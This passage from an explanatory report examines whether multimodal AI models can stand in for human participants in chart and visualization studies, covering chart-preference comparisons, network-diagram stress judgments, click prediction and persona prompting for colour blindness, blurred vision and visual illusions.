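For example, one question asked which stocks had changed most over 30 days and how those changes compared with the past year. The four leading models chose a ranked bar chart over a scatter plot in all 40 runs, and only one participant preferred the scatter plot.

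Another question was which video game genres had dominated sales over time. Nine of the ten participants preferred a stacked area chart, in which coloured bands show each genre's sales. The models mostly preferred a heatmap, a grid in which each cell's colour shows one genre's sales in one year. Both Claude models chose the heatmap in all ten runs, GPT-5 Chat in eight and GPT-4V in six. For the Claude models, the divergence on this pair must be at least 0.76.

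Bakshi and colleagues conclude that the models chose the chart that answered the question most precisely, while people chose the one that took less effort to understand. This is plausible, but they didn't measure effort, and they left the readability ratings for later work. They also didn't test whether people understood the data better with the chart they preferred. An overseer who needs the value for one genre in one year might do better with the heatmap, even if she likes it less.

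The panel is also a poor guide to what a board would prefer. All ten participants often read charts, nine were highly confident in reading them, and they regularly used AI spreadsheet tools. Ten people are also too few to measure a preference precisely. Even if the wider population were evenly divided between two charts, a group of ten would split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time.

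### Models as participants in experiments

The main argument for using models as substitute viewers is that they cost less. The 20 participants in the VisPuzzle experiment each received $30 for about 50 minutes, or $600 in total. A model can answer the same questions in minutes, so a designer could try ten versions of a chart before recruiting anyone. GPT-4o-mini's order of chart types matched people's, which made this idea more attractive, but the match disappeared when Guo and colleagues changed the labels or colours.

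*Exploring MLLMs Perception of Network Visualization Principles* repeated an experiment with models as the participants. The task used network diagrams, in which dots represent items and lines represent the links between them. A diagram has low stress if the distance between each pair of dots matches the number of links it takes to get from one to the other. Participants saw two diagrams of the same network and had to say which had lower stress, or say that they were equal. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

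The original experiment had three groups of people. Untrained novices received an explanation of stress. Trained novices also learned whether their answers to nine practice questions were right. Experts received only a short instruction, because they already knew the concept. The models received matching prompts. The prompt for the trained condition included solved examples, and the prompt for the expert condition only told the models that they were experts.

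| Condition | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67% | 74.5% | 81.5% | 78.2% |
| Trained | 75.3% | 77.3% | 81.5% | 78.7% |
| Expert | 77.2% | 69.9% | 67.6% | 54.2% |

People and models had fairly similar overall accuracy, but the conditions affected them differently. Practice with feedback helped people but made little difference to the models. Among people, experts were the most accurate, but all three models did worst when the prompt called them experts. When they weren't given a definition, the models often wrote about "visual stress", as if the question were about how cluttered a diagram looked.

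The averages also hid that people recognised about half of the equal-stress pairs as equal, while GPT-4o and Gemini almost never did. With a more detailed prompt, both models became about 10 points more accurate than human experts on the remaining pairs. That accuracy would be useful in a measuring tool, but a designer who used these models in place of human readers would underestimate how often people misread the diagrams.

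The models' explanations sounded like people's, mentioning crossing lines, evenly spread dots and lines of similar length. But when a model gave such a reason for its choice, the diagrams supported that reason only slightly more often than chance. A convincing explanation from a model used in place of a human viewer is therefore weak evidence of what the model saw.

The researchers advise against replacing people with models in such experiments, but they think models could be useful in pilot tests. The models seldom answered "the same", which could have revealed a problem with the wording, because two diagrams rarely have exactly the same stress. A pilot could also show that a task is far too easy or too hard. The models judged newly drawn diagrams, not the ones people saw, so the experiment can't show whether models and people misjudged the same pairs. In the 45-model study of grouping,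 similar accuracy was a poor indicator of whether models and people made the same errors.

In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 as substitutes for the human participants in 12 studies that companies had already run. The 3,431 participants had each seen an image, usually of a website or an app, and clicked where they would go first to complete a task. One study used diagrams. The distribution of the models' clicks differed significantly from that of people's clicks in 53 percent of the tasks. The models did not necessarily match people well in the remaining tasks, since a statistical test can miss real differences.

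Detailed descriptions of the participants, step-by-step reasoning and more random answers didn't make the models meaningfully more accurate, but they could make the responses more believable, which could make wrong answers harder to spot. Kuric and colleagues work for UXtweak, a company whose platform runs such studies with people, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

### Asking a model to be someone else

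A bank might try to get more humanlike answers by giving the model a persona, such as a board member with red-green colour blindness. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) compared models' answers under personas with data from earlier studies of real people. None of the tests used charts, but several concerned abilities that chart readers need, such as telling colours apart and reading small print.

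In the colour test, participants arrange 15 coloured caps in order of hue. Colour-blind people make mistakes typical of their type of colour blindness. Each model received 20 arrangements for each of three types. With a persona that named the type, Claude Opus 5.5 made the right kind of mistake in 44 of the 60 arrangements, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 37 and GPT-6 Sol in 13. A textbook rule produces the right kind of mistake in all 60 without any model. Claude and Gemini usually imitated green-blindness correctly, but often gave the same answer for red-blindness as for green-blindness.

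Changing the image worked much better. When Chen altered the colours to show what a colour-blind person would see and left out the persona, the models made the expected kind of mistake in 54 to 59 of the 60 cases.

Giving 14 models a persona with extremely poor eyesight also had no effect on how well any of them recognised objects in clear photos. With the persona for the strongest blur, the models still named 84 to 98 percent of the objects, while people who saw equally blurred photos could only guess. When the models saw the blurred photos, all of them became less accurate, and seven lost as much accuracy as people did. The models could also make errors on similar photos to people, with an error consistency of up to 0.35, compared with 0.40 between two people.

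Personas also removed differences between people. In one study, all 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two-line subtitles to three-line ones, compared with 14 of 27 English viewers. Every persona preferred two lines, so a panel of ten personas could be as unanimous as ten runs of the same model. Showing a model ten of a person's earlier choices helped it predict the rest, but a simple statistical predictor did about as well with the same choices, and adding the persona didn't help further.

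Models did better when Chen asked them to estimate how people would answer than when he asked them to answer as a person. The table shows this for ten types of visual illusion, with the effect on people set at 100 percent.

| Model | Effect on the model's own answers | Effect the model predicted for people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 8% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 85% |

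The illusions hardly affected these models' answers, even though the models contained the information that people fall for them. A persona can occasionally bring out this information. Gemini showed 84 percent of the human effect when told to answer as a young adult, but the same kind of persona barely changed the other two models' answers.

Predictions can still be badly wrong. Gemini and GPT-6 Sol predicted almost no effect from one illusion that strongly misleads people, while Claude and Gemini predicted an effect four to five times too large for a weak one. It took human data to tell which predictions to trust. Models may also have learned how people respond to visual illusions from more than a century of writing by researchers, but no such record exists for the bank's new chart.

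The bank could use software to show the chart's colours as a colour-blind board member would see them, then ask a model to read the altered image. It could check whether a truncated axis will mislead the board by asking the model what share of readers would call the difference large, then asking a few people the same question. Chen recommends comparing such results with real people's answers and with a simple rule, checking individual answers as well as averages, and keeping a model's predictions about readers separate from its own answers. A persona may point to a possible problem, but only people who have the condition can confirm it.
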